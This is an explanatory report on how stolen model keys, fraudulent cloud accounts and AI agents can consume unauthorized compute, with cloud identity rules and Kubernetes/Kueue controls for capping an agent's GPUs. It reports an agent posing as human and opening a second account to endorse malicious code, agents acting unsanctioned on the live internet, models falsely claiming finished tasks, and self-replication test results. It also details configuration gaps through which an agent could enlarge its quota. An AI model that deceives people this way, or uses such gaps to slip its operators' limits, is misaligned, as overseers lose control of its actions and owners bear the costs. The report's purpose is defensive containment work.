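Unauthorized machines and unauthorized model access leave different traces. A GPU machine rented by an intruder appears in the account's list of running machines, counts toward a quota, and stays there until someone deletes it. A model call may last only a few seconds and leave nothing running. The account owner will eventually see the charge, but may never learn what the intruder used the model for unless detailed logs were kept.

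Early LLMjackers used models that the victim had already enabled. By mid-2024, according to CyberInsider, they had begun using stolen credentials to enable additional models. Sysdig warned at the time that the most expensive models could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day.

### Losses of more than $100,000 in a day

Google has since seen charges of that size in real incidents. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2, draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the main figures, which are more than $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents and up to $1 million at some organizations before they revoked the access. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) points out that Google gives no number of victims and no total loss. Google selected these large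 cases, so they don't show what a typical theft costs.

The thieves usually got in with a stolen cloud credential. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which they turned on model services that the victim had never used. A company with no AI project of its own can therefore receive a large bill for AI models.

Some groups steal the access and others resell it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a resale service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. One of the thieves supplying this service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. That is at least 17 calls a second, at an average of up to $2 each if those calls account for the whole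 bill.

METR (2026), the AI evaluation group, describes one theft in much more detail. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented machine, behind an application that was supposed to require a login. The researcher had built the application with AI help, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the machine and got an agent to reveal its key for publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

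METR's staff did not notice the theft sooner because they often run large evaluations and were used to seeing heavy usage and spurious errors. METR also could not set a spending limit on this kind of key, and because the credits were free, it received no bill that might have alerted staff. They discovered the theft when they realized that a large increase in usage did not come from any evaluation.

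The agent in this case gave a very valuable credential to a stranger who asked for it, but took no compute for itself. An operator can avoid this by keeping the credential in a gateway, a separate service that adds it to the agent's model calls. Someone who controlled the agent's machine could still send calls through the gateway, but only until the operator noticed and shut the machine down.

A small customer may find the theft sooner and still be unable to afford it. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally paid Google about $180 a month. In February 2026, someone used their stolen key to run up $82,314 in two days. The developers say Google has not offered to adjust the bill. A hard limit at ten times their normal spending would have stopped the loss at about $1,800. Choosing a limit would have been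 harder for METR because its legitimate use is so large and irregular.

The table compares how fast these losses grew, with the DN42 agent's rented machines for reference.

| Case | Reported cost | Period | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen access used by the resale service | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $125,000 |
| Mexican developers' stolen key | $82,314 | 2 days | About $1,700 |
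| METR's stolen key | About $600,000 | 3 weeks | About $1,200 |
| DN42 agent | $6,531 | About a day | About $270 |

The eight-GPU machine in the DN42 section costs $33.16 an hour, so $125,000 would rent almost 3,800 of them for an hour. Very few customers have a quota that large. This compares only prices, since a model provider charges for more than the hardware, but it shows how quickly charges for model calls can add up when nothing limits them.

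AWS's new AI budgets suit this problem better than they suit the DN42 operator's, because they can block Bedrock within minutes. At the resale service's rate, a ten-minute delay would still cost about $21,000.

### Computation that GPU quotas don't count

A GPU quota limits the machines that a customer can rent. Calls to a hosted model run on the provider's GPUs, so an agent can make them even if the customer's quota is zero. The agent can't mine cryptocurrency through these calls, but it can have the model write code, analyze data or plan its next steps.

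Model access through a hijacked account may be the kind of computation an agent can use most easily. Apart from the model, an agent is mostly ordinary software, instructions and saved notes, which a cheap machine can store and run. With a key to a suitable model, an agent could keep working after its operator cut off its original access, or run additional agents, without renting a GPU.

Criminals already run an agent on other people's models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the security company Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a decoy AI service in the summer of 2026. The operators tell the agent to use unprotected models to plan and carry out break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The owner of each model pays for the agent's reasoning. The decoy recorded the instructions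 without carrying them out, so Symantec's finding doesn't show how well the agent works. People also built the agent and told it what to do, so this isn't a case of an agent deciding to steal compute.

An agent that depends on a hosted model is easier to stop than one running a model on its own machine, because the provider handles every call and can refuse them once someone cancels the key. The resale service has announced several outages to its customers, which probably happened because victims found the thefts and revoked their keys. But revoking keys requires someone to notice the theft, and the service could return with other stolen keys.

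To limit an agent's total compute, an operator needs a cap on tokens or model spending as well as a GPU quota. The operator also has to decide which model services the agent can reach. An agent that only deploys websites has no obvious need for permission to enable new model services.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

None of these reports compares customers who used a remedy with customers who did not, so their recommendations are based on cases rather than measured results. AWS, Microsoft and Unit 42 also sell products that carry out some of what they recommend.

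Some evidence supports multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In nearly all the cases Microsoft investigated, the compromised accounts lacked it. Estimating how much it helps would also require knowing how many accounts without it were never compromised. It protects the login, so it doesn't help much once a thief has a key or token that a program uses. Markovic describes a group that got around both passwords and multifactor authentication by tricking people into pasting active access tokens into a fake portal. An agent normally uses a key or token too, so multifactor authentication is more useful on the accounts of people who can widen the agent's permissions.

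AWS and Unit 42 both recommend replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire. Expiry would rarely prevent a theft, since the AWS miners started within ten minutes and Unit 42 has seen criminals add stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes, though it could still limit the losses. For example, METR lost an average of about $29,000 in credits a day, so a key that expired after a day might have saved most of the $600,000. However, the attacker also had lasting access to the researcher's machine and might have collected each replacement key.

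According to Sugue, Google's advice includes spending caps, quotas for each model, and keys restricted to certain models and amounts of use. If a hard cap works promptly, the loss can't go far beyond it, though this argument rests more on arithmetic than on field data. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no token limit because they don't want to interrupt customers' work. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

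A spending cap also works only if the identity it limits cannot change it. Unit 42 warns that criminals with a privileged developer account can remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. An agent with the same permissions could do this too. The agent's role should therefore not include permission to change spending limits or raise quotas.

Google also advises customers to deny access to model services by default, as Duggan notes, and to treat any unauthorized activation as a critical security incident. This advice suits a company that uses no hosted models, because any activation is suspicious and false alarms should be rare. It would not have helped METR, because the stolen key belonged to an account that already used models heavily.

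Unit 42 suggests network restrictions, where available, so that a stolen key doesn't work outside the company's network. That would stop most resale of stolen access, but not an agent that makes unauthorized calls from inside the network. The operator would have to rely on permissions, spending limits and records of the agent's calls instead.

Providers can sometimes act before the customer does. Okta, which sells identity management software, reports that some AI companies now detect this kind of abuse, log the affected users out and remove their stored payment cards. This may limit further charges, but Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering what the provider has already billed.

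## Opening new accounts: tests of AI agents and the record of human fraud

The owner of a hijacked cloud account eventually notices an unexpected bill and complains. When a fraudster or an AI agent opens a new account, there is no other owner to notice the charges, and the provider often bears the loss. Most published evidence on whether agents can open such accounts comes from simulations, while the evidence on how much the accounts can cost comes from human fraud.

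### What RepliBench measured

In spring 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether a model could set up running copies of itself without human help. The tests cover four skills: getting the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or compute, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. AISI divides these skills into 20 task families, and reports 86 individual tasks in one place and 65 in another.

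In one family of tests, the agent must sign up for an AWS account, which includes confirming an email address and a phone number. In another, it must pass a simple know-your-customer check using fabricated identity documents. AISI ran all the tests in a sandbox and, where possible, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors.

AISI tested seven models and scored them by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. A model can score above 50% on a task even if it fails more than nine in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 50% when p is about 6.7%.

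Whether that is too forgiving depends on what happens after a failed attempt. A real provider may connect a failed sign-up with the next one, which would make the tenth attempt harder than the first. But if nobody tracks failures, an agent can try far more than ten times. With a 6.7% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time.

The models were good at navigating compute providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. None passed the know-your-customer check, and many of their fake documents were crude. AISI concluded that models would have trouble using ordinary financial services without human help. It also expected scores on the know-your-customer check to improve substantially, because better image generators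 had come out since the tests.

Some scores may understate what the models could do. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, refuse after noticing that they were in a simulation, or skip parts that seemed unethical. A refusal lowers the score even if the model could have done the task, and a provider can't count on the next model refusing.

In another respect, the scores make replication look easier than it is, because RepliBench tests each skill separately. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four successive stages would finish all four only 13% of the time. A real provider could also suspend the account partway through. AISI says a model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could.

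### What has changed since 2025

The models in those tests are now old. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at obtaining compute and money than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The report gives no separate score for the know-your-customer check, so AISI's prediction about that check has not been tested publicly.

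As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results, but other tests suggest that the later stages have become easier. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests in which agents tried to break into new servers and copy themselves there, which requires no account.

The best evidence on agents opening accounts came by accident, from a cybersecurity test. In July 2026, AISI ran a single challenge 122 times with several models. AISI (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations, in 10 of those runs. Defense One (2026) describes an Anthropic agent that pretended to be human and submitted malicious code on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent then created a second account, posing as an impartial developer, to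 endorse the code.

This agent opened a false account on a real service with real sign-up checks, without being asked to. The account was meant for deception rather than for obtaining compute, and a GitHub account is much easier to get than a cloud account with a large GPU quota. But GitHub also runs code for its users, and people had already found ways to get compute from large numbers of free accounts.

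### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

PurpleUrchin was a cryptomining campaign that ran largely on free and trial accounts. Sysdig, which first reported it in October 2022, found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at the application host Heroku and 900 at Buddy, a service for building and testing software, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* puts the known total by January 2023 at more than 130,000 accounts, over 100,000 of them at Heroku, and attributes the campaign to a group based in South Africa.

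At its peak in November 2022, the group was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute with conventional automation rather than an AI agent. Opening small accounts in bulk was therefore possible before language models could use a web browser well. An agent might be able to adapt when a provider redesigns its sign-up page, whereas a script usually breaks and somebody has to repair it.

Nobody has published a total for the losses. One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspects that others were much larger. Sysdig estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month, and that accounts at the other services cost their providers $7 to $10. At those rates, all 130,000 accounts would have cost roughly $0.9 million to $2 million if each had lasted one month. Unit 42 doesn't report how long the accounts lasted, so the real total could be well outside this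 range.

Sysdig calculated that providers would spend more than $100,000 for every Monero coin the group mined. Even at about $460 a coin, the price implied by CrowdStrike's January 2026 case, the providers' cost would be more than 200 times what the miners earned. The group could tolerate this waste because it wasn't paying. A researcher quoted by TechTarget expected services to respond by raising prices or withdrawing their free tiers, so other users may eventually pay.

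Unit 42 traced the group's activity to August 2019, more than three years before Sysdig's report. Unit 42's much higher count came from over 250 gigabytes of data from the group's own containers, together with access logs. A single provider would have seen only the accounts on its service, each of which used very little compute.

A free account may be more useful to an AI agent than to a cryptocurrency miner. Mining depends on processing power, and free accounts offer little of it, but an agent that calls a hosted model can run on a modest machine.

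### Charles Parks and $3.5 million in unpaid computing

Charles O. Parks III, a Nebraska man who promoted himself as a cryptocurrency influencer, used far fewer accounts and got far more from each. Between January and August 2021, he defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million in computing resources, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. That averages about $14,000 a day. He used the resources to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency.

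Parks registered accounts under various names and companies and lied about what the computing was for. The providers gave him higher levels of service and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), let him defer payment. Extending this credit was probably their most expensive mistake. A provider that charges in advance, or stops service at the first missed payment, can't accumulate losses on that scale from a handful of accounts.

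The providers asked Parks about unusual data usage and growing unpaid balances, but he deflected their questions. Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, reports from the indictment that he had five accounts at one provider. Twice, the provider suspended an account for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity," but the suspension applied only to that account, and he began using a new one within a day.

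The criminal case moved much more slowly. Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, leaving restitution to be decided later. Such a sentence may deter people, including those who might direct an agent to commit fraud, but it seems unlikely to deter an agent acting without instructions.

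### What checks at sign-up can stop

An identity check makes it harder for one person to return under many names. It would have been most useful against Parks after the first suspension, when the provider could have refused him another account. It might not have stopped him from opening the first one, since he was a real person with real companies and could presumably have proved it.

An agent has no identity documents, so it has to use its operator's, steal someone else's or fabricate them. Image generation has improved so much that the failures in RepliBench are a poor reason to rely on a check that only looks at pictures. Comparing a document with an official record is safer because it doesn't depend on how convincing the picture looks. Neither check helps if an agent signs up in its employer's name with the employer's genuine details.

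A provider can confirm at sign-up that a card exists, but this doesn't guarantee that the customer will pay the bill. Unit 42 has high confidence that PurpleUrchin opened some accounts with fake profiles and card information. Prepayment protects against unpaid bills better than a card check does.

The organization running an agent can also make sign-up difficult, without relying on the provider to recognize a false identity. The AWS test in RepliBench included email and text-message verification, and a real account usually needs a payment method as well. An agent that deploys websites or trains models rarely needs its own inbox, phone number or payment card, so the organization can withhold all three. Egress control can block a cloud provider's sign-up pages, though the agent may need other parts of the same site.

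Trial limits cap the loss from each account, but not the number of accounts. Halving a trial's allowance saves nothing if a fraudster opens twice as many accounts, and PurpleUrchin shows how large that number can get. Limits on the type of machine are more dependable. If a trial includes no GPUs, opening a thousand trials still provides no GPUs, although it may provide many places to run an agent's software.

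Providers can limit the use of multiple accounts by linking them. A provider compares details such as payment methods, contact information and patterns of use, and treats accounts that seem to belong together as one customer with one allowance. This could have exposed Parks's replacement accounts, and it could also counter an agent that collects free workers under several aliases. But unrelated people at a university or a large company can look alike, and a provider that links accounts too readily will lock out honest customers. Each provider also sees only its own accounts. Parks used two providers and PurpleUrchin used several, so catching all of their accounts would have required companies to share information about suspected fraud, which would reduce customers' privacy.

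As with hijacked accounts, a request for more machines or more credit is a good point to intervene, and a provider that checks these requests carefully can be less strict about a $10 trial. Parks got through that stage with a false explanation, and language models can easily write plausible ones. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking for a deposit than by asking for a business plan.

Neither Unit 42 nor the Justice Department measures how well any of these checks works. The two cases show where particular checks failed or were missing, but they can't show how many other fraudsters gave up at sign-up.

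### US rules on identifying cloud customers

The US government has tried to make some identity checks compulsory. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). In October 2023, President Biden extended the plan to foreign resellers and added reporting on the training of large AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the identity requirement came from the 2021 order.

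The Commerce Department proposed a rule covering both parts in January 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* sets out the main duties for providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out basic computing resources. Each provider would have to create a customer identification program, make sure its foreign resellers had one too, verify foreign customers' identities, and report certain transactions involving large AI models. Providers would have a year to set up their programs after the rule became final, according to Mondaq.

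The rule appears never to have become final. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, listed it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. The identity verification company VOVE ID was still waiting for the final version in 2026, according to its *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*. Providers can still check identities voluntarily.

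Supporters of the proposal were mainly concerned with national security. ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* reports that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, named Chinese competition as a particular focus. The department also wanted to keep foreign attackers from using US cloud services against critical infrastructure. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* notes the department's point that other industries already have similar requirements, and banking is the obvious example.

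The main objections concern cost and breadth. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, call the duties potentially burdensome and the definition of covered services "expansive". It includes content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, which mostly deliver or direct internet traffic and which an agent could not use to train a model. The reporting duty had a similar problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, its definition could cover every sufficiently large AI model, and it left the Commerce Secretary to set the technical thresholds later. A proper identity check might also cost more than a small free account is worth, which would give providers another reason to stop offering such accounts.

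The proposal would defend against AI agents only in some cases. It would require providers to verify only foreign customers, so it could have affected PurpleUrchin but not Parks, who lived in Nebraska. An agent that signed up in a US company's name would also count as a domestic customer. The rule might still help indirectly, because providers would have to collect some information about every customer to decide which ones are foreign. They could use the same information to link accounts.

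A newer US rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, controls chips instead of accounts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wants to stop customers from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centers therefore have a strong reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but much less reason to look into a new account with one small machine.

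## Limiting an agent's share of a Kubernetes cluster

An agent that works inside its employer's own cluster already has an identity and a legitimate reason to use GPUs, so it doesn't have to pass a sign-up check. Administrators have to let it submit jobs without letting it enlarge its own share. Suppose a company has 64 GPUs in one Kubernetes cluster. One team's agent submits training jobs in the team's namespace, which has 8 of those GPUs and may borrow up to 4 more that other teams aren't using.

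Kubernetes can enforce this arrangement, but it takes several settings working together, and some of the defaults are looser than the arrangement requires.

### Using a quota and changing it

The agent needs permission to create jobs in the team's namespace and to read their status and logs. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends least privilege, which here means a custom role with only those permissions. Assigning a built-in role is quicker, but most allow more than the agent needs.

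According to the Kubernetes documentation on roles, someone who holds the built-in "admin" role within one namespace can change most things there and even create new roles, but can't change the resource quota or the namespace itself. The "cluster-admin" role, even when granted for a single namespace, gives full control over everything inside, including the quota.

An agent with the weaker "edit" role can't view or change roles, but it can read the namespace's secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace. It therefore effectively has the permissions of the most powerful account there, and can raise quotas if that account can. Administrators should keep powerful service accounts out of any namespace where an agent can run pods.

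Kubernetes has a safeguard against agents that try to give themselves more permissions. A user can create or change a role only if they already have every permission in it, and a similar rule covers assigning roles. The "escalate" and "bind" permissions lift these restrictions, so the agent should have neither. Wildcards are also risky, because a role that covers every kind of object will cover kinds that administrators add later, such as job queues.

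An agent can sometimes get a larger quota without permission to change it. The Kubernetes documentation on quotas suggests writing a program that detects demand in a namespace, adds machines and raises the quota. If an agent's requests count as demand, the agent can enlarge its share by asking for more. Such a program needs a fixed maximum quota for each namespace.

The cluster in this example also uses Kueue, open-source software that queues jobs on Kubernetes and decides when each may start. Kueue's *Setup RBAC* describes two ready-made roles. The user role can manage jobs but only view queues, while the administrator role can change the queues and their quotas. Administrators can also combine permissions, for example to let a team lead edit the team's queue and its workloads, which are Kueue's records of each job. The team lead's permissions are too broad for the agent, because a workload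 record contains the job's priority and time limit.

The table shows the access the agent needs and the risk of giving it more.

| Object | Access the agent needs | Risk if the agent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the team's namespace | Create and view | None beyond the limits below |
| The team's queue | View | It could send jobs to a queue with a larger quota |
| Cluster-wide queues | None | It could raise its quota or borrowing limit |
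| Resource quota | View | It could raise or delete the ceiling |
| Namespaces | None | It could create one without a quota, or change the labels that decide which rules apply |
| Roles and role assignments | None | It could pass its own permissions to other accounts |

### Tokens, admission policies and pod security

A role limits what an agent may request, and a stolen copy of the agent's token can work only until the token expires. Podala Narasimha recommends tokens that expire quickly and that only one named service will accept. Sandboxes that run code written by the agent should have no token, so an administrator has to turn off the one Kubernetes provides by default.

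Short-lived tokens don't limit how long an agent has access to the cluster, because Kubernetes keeps replacing them. They also don't limit how long its jobs run. An agent with a one-hour token can start a job that holds eight GPUs for a week.

Kubernetes has a built-in admission control policy type, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, in which administrators write short rules that the control plane applies to each matching request. Using the agent's token outside its normal tools doesn't bypass these rules, because every request to the control plane goes through them.

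Podala Narasimha includes a sample policy that stops agents from deleting services, scaling services to zero or changing anything in the control plane's namespaces. These rules prevent outages but do little about overuse. The policy covers Deployments and StatefulSets, which Kubernetes uses mainly for long-running services, but not the jobs that a training agent submits. It also sets a minimum number of copies for a service but no maximum.

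On the shared cluster, an administrator would instead require each of the agent's jobs to name the team's queue, request no more than 12 GPUs, include a time limit and use an ordinary priority. This policy checks each request separately, so ten jobs of 12 GPUs each would all pass, and the administrator would also need a quota to limit the total.

Pod Security Standards are ready-made rules about how much access a pod may have to the machine it runs on. The strictest standard, "restricted", blocks pods that are privileged, share the machine's network or processes, or open the machine's files directly. It would block privileged pods like those OpenAI's agents created in July 2026. An administrator has to turn it on, usually one namespace at a time. The standards don't limit how many GPUs a pod can request, so a pod that meets the strictest one can still request all eight.

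### Counting GPUs

An administrator can set a resource quota of 12 GPUs on the team's namespace as an outer limit on the agent's jobs. The Kubernetes project advises administrators to restrict who can change or delete the quota, for instance with an admission policy. This adds a second layer of protection if someone later assigns the agent too broad a role.

When a Deployment would exceed the quota, Kubernetes accepts the Deployment but doesn't create all of its pods. An agent that reads only the first response may think it has the machines, and an agent that notices the missing pods may treat them as a temporary fault and resubmit the request. Administrators can also limit the number of objects in a namespace, such as jobs, so that repeated submissions don't pile up.

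Quotas count GPUs regardless of power, so eight old GPUs use as much quota as eight new ones. Kueue can keep separate quotas for different GPU models, or convert each model into credits. Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* gives an example in which one type of GPU counts as 10 credits, another as 40 and a CPU as 1. A pod with two 10-credit GPUs, one 40-credit GPU and one CPU uses 61 credits.

Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), a newer way to request GPUs on Kubernetes, makes it harder to count GPUs toward a quota. A pod normally requests a number of GPUs under the vendor's name for them. With DRA, it claims devices from a class that the administrator has defined, so the same GPU may have two or more names in the cluster. Kubernetes can count both kinds of request toward the same quota, but only if the administrator has linked the names. An organization that adopts DRA and keeps its old quota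 should check that the quota also covers claims.

Administrators must also set up this link in Kueue. Kueue's configuration reference describes how to match each device class to a resource in the quota. Kueue can also count part of a GPU, such as a share of its memory, though some of these features must be enabled first. By default, a queue's quota must list every resource that a job needs. An administrator can make Kueue ignore unlisted resources, but the agent could then use a newly installed type of GPU without any limit from the queue.

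### Borrowing through Kueue

A user submits a job to a queue in the team's namespace, and that queue points to a cluster-wide queue that holds the quota. Kueue keeps the job waiting until the quota has room for it, and then the Kubernetes scheduler chooses the machines.

Cluster-wide queues can belong to a cohort, a group whose members can borrow each other's unused quota. Each queue has its own quota and may also have a borrowing limit. According to Kueue's reference documentation, a queue can use up to the sum of the two if the other queues have enough unused quota. In the example, this is 8 + 4 = 12 GPUs.

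The borrowing limit is optional, and without one a queue can borrow everything the others aren't using. If the administrator of the 64-GPU cluster forgot to set it, the agent could take all 64 GPUs over a weekend when no one else was using them. In an example from Kueue's guide for administrators, team A has 9 processors and a borrowing limit of 6, so it can use at most 15. Team B has 12 and no limit, so it can use all 21 when team A is idle. A team can set a lending limit to protect some of its quota, but by default all of it can be borrowed.

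Other defaults affect which jobs Kueue controls. A new cluster-wide queue accepts no jobs until an administrator selects the namespaces they can come from, although the setup examples open the queue to every namespace. The default for jobs that name no queue is less cautious. According to Kueue's documentation, Kueue doesn't manage these jobs, and they normally start immediately. On the shared cluster, such a job wouldn't count toward either the 8 GPUs or the 4.

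Kueue's documentation lists several ways to close this gap, including a default queue for jobs that don't name one. *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* describes a setting that makes Kueue hold these jobs until they have a queue and enough quota. *Setup a Job Admission Policy* instead shows how to reject them at submission. That policy applies only in namespaces with a certain label, which is another reason not to let the agent change namespace labels.

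The namespace's resource quota is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on Kueue. If a configuration mistake lets a job skip the queue, the agent still can't hold more than 12 GPUs in that namespace. Bugs in Kueue are another reason to have a backup. The release notes for a preview of version 0.20 list a fix for a quota bypass that affected one type of job.

An agent can also delay or stop other teams' work without exceeding its quota. Priority classes are named priority levels for pods, and an agent that can choose any class could give all its jobs a high priority. Every namespace can use a class unless an administrator restricts it. Kubernetes can limit a high-priority class to namespaces that have a matching quota, but a quota tied to a priority class counts pods, processors and memory, not GPUs.

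Kueue normally orders queued jobs by their pods' priority, but administrators can also define separate priorities for queuing. They would have to restrict the agent's use of those too.

A pod can also keep other teams' pods off its machine, or out of a larger part of the cluster, if it carries a placement rule against sharing that space with them. Administrators can block rules that apply across namespaces by setting a quota of zero for pods that use them.

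### What happens to a request for 16 GPUs

Suppose the agent requests 16 GPUs to finish its training run sooner. The table shows how Kueue handles this request and some smaller ones when the team's own eight GPUs are free and nobody else is waiting.

| Request | GPUs other teams could lend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One job with 8 GPUs | 0 | Runs |
| One job with 12 GPUs | 4 or more | Runs, borrowing 4 |
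| One job with 12 GPUs | 2 | Waits |
| One job with 16 GPUs | 56 | Can't run |
| Four jobs with 4 GPUs each | 4 or more | Three run and one waits |

The 16-GPU job can't run even if every other team is idle, because the ceiling is 12. Splitting it into four smaller jobs doesn't help either, since Kueue counts the queue's total usage.

An oversized job can still block other jobs while it waits, depending on which of Kueue's two queueing methods is used. Under the strict method, an older job that can't start holds up every newer job behind it, even those that would fit. The agent's 16-GPU request could therefore block its own team's work until somebody removed it. The other method lets smaller jobs go ahead. An admission policy that rejects any job above 12 GPUs avoids the problem under both methods, and the agent gets an error right away instead of waiting for GPUs it will never get.

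### Limiting how long jobs run

A ceiling of 12 GPUs doesn't limit how much computation the agent does over time. Eight GPUs held for a week come to 8 × 168 = 1,344 GPU-hours, and 12 come to 2,016. At the $33.16 an hour used earlier for an eight-GPU machine, the eight GPUs would cost about $5,570 for the week.

Kueue can stop a job after a set time. According to Kueue's *Workload*, a job has no time limit by default, and users can set one with a label on the job. The agent, which writes the job, therefore chooses its own limit. The administrator should add an admission rule that requires the label and rejects values above, say, four hours.

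If Kueue interrupts a job and restarts it later, it counts the time from every run toward the job's limit. But when the job reaches its limit and Kueue shuts it down, the count returns to zero. Someone with permission to reactivate the job could then give it the full time again, which is another reason the agent shouldn't be able to edit workload records.

Without Kueue, an administrator can still require every pod in a namespace to have a deadline by setting a quota of zero for pods that lack one. Kubernetes accepts any deadline, even one years away, so an admission rule has to set the maximum here as well.

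A time limit on each job doesn't cap an agent's total use, because the agent can submit a new job when the last one ends. With a four-hour limit, an eight-GPU job uses at most 32 GPU-hours, but 42 of these jobs in a row use 1,344 GPU-hours, the same as one job running all week. Kueue has an option to consider past use when ordering the jobs waiting in different teams' queues, with older use counting for less. This makes a heavy user wait longer when other teams want the same GPUs, but it doesn't stop that user when they don't.

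The quota on the number of jobs can serve as a crude compute budget, because finished jobs count toward it until someone deletes them. If the agent is limited to 12 GPUs and ten jobs in the namespace, each with a four-hour limit, it can use at most 480 GPU-hours before an administrator has to delete finished jobs. This works only if the agent can't delete its jobs or set them to be deleted automatically.

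A more flexible option is Kueue's admission check, which holds a job until a separate program approves it. The check is separate from Kubernetes' own admission control and runs while the job is in the queue. An organization could use a program that tracks GPU-hours for each agent and refuses new jobs when that agent's budget runs out, but it would have to supply the program and the budget rules itself.

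### The architecture in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper combines many of these controls into an architecture specifically for agents. Its threat model includes prompt injection, benign failure, malicious tools, harmful code that the agent writes, and employees who use an agent to get around their own limits. For example, a researcher who is allowed two GPUs on the shared cluster might ask the agent for 12.

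The paper describes seven technical layers and another layer for human approval, budgets and the agent's level of autonomy. The table shows how the seven technical layers apply to the shared cluster.

| Layer | Main controls | Use on the shared GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate account for each agent, with short-lived tokens | Administrators can tell the agent's jobs from other people's |
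| Authorization and admission | Narrow roles and admission policies | Caps each job's size and protects the quota |
| Execution isolation | Stronger separation between a program and its machine | Makes it harder to take over a machine and its GPUs |
| Network | A short list of permitted outside addresses | Blocks most mining traffic |
| Tool mediation | A gateway that checks every tool call | Can reject or hold an oversized job |
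| Data and secrets | Credentials stored where the agent can't read them | Keeps stronger credentials out of the agent's reach |
| Runtime detection | Monitoring of programs and requests | Can reveal unexpected activity |

The gateway is the biggest change from an ordinary cluster. The agent has no network route to the control plane and can act only by calling tools. The gateway checks the details of each call, including who requested it, and passes the calls it allows to a separate tool server that holds the Kubernetes credential. The gateway can limit the agent to what both the agent and the requesting person are allowed to do, so the researcher with two GPUs would get only two. When a call needs a person's approval, the approval covers that exact call and then expires, so an agent couldn't reuse approval for one 12-GPU job to run another.

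The seven layers do not include GPU quotas or job queues. The paper proposes budgets for tool calls, changes to the cluster, model tokens and spending, but not for GPU-hours. An administrator who followed it would still need the quota, borrowing limit and time limit from the previous sections.

The paper's emergency shutdown procedure has a related gap. Staff revoke the agent's credentials, stop its pod, cut off its network and end its gateway sessions. This prevents new requests, but jobs the agent has already submitted run in their own pods and can keep their GPUs. Staff could recover those GPUs by setting the Kueue queue to "hold and drain", which keeps new jobs from starting and evicts the ones already running.

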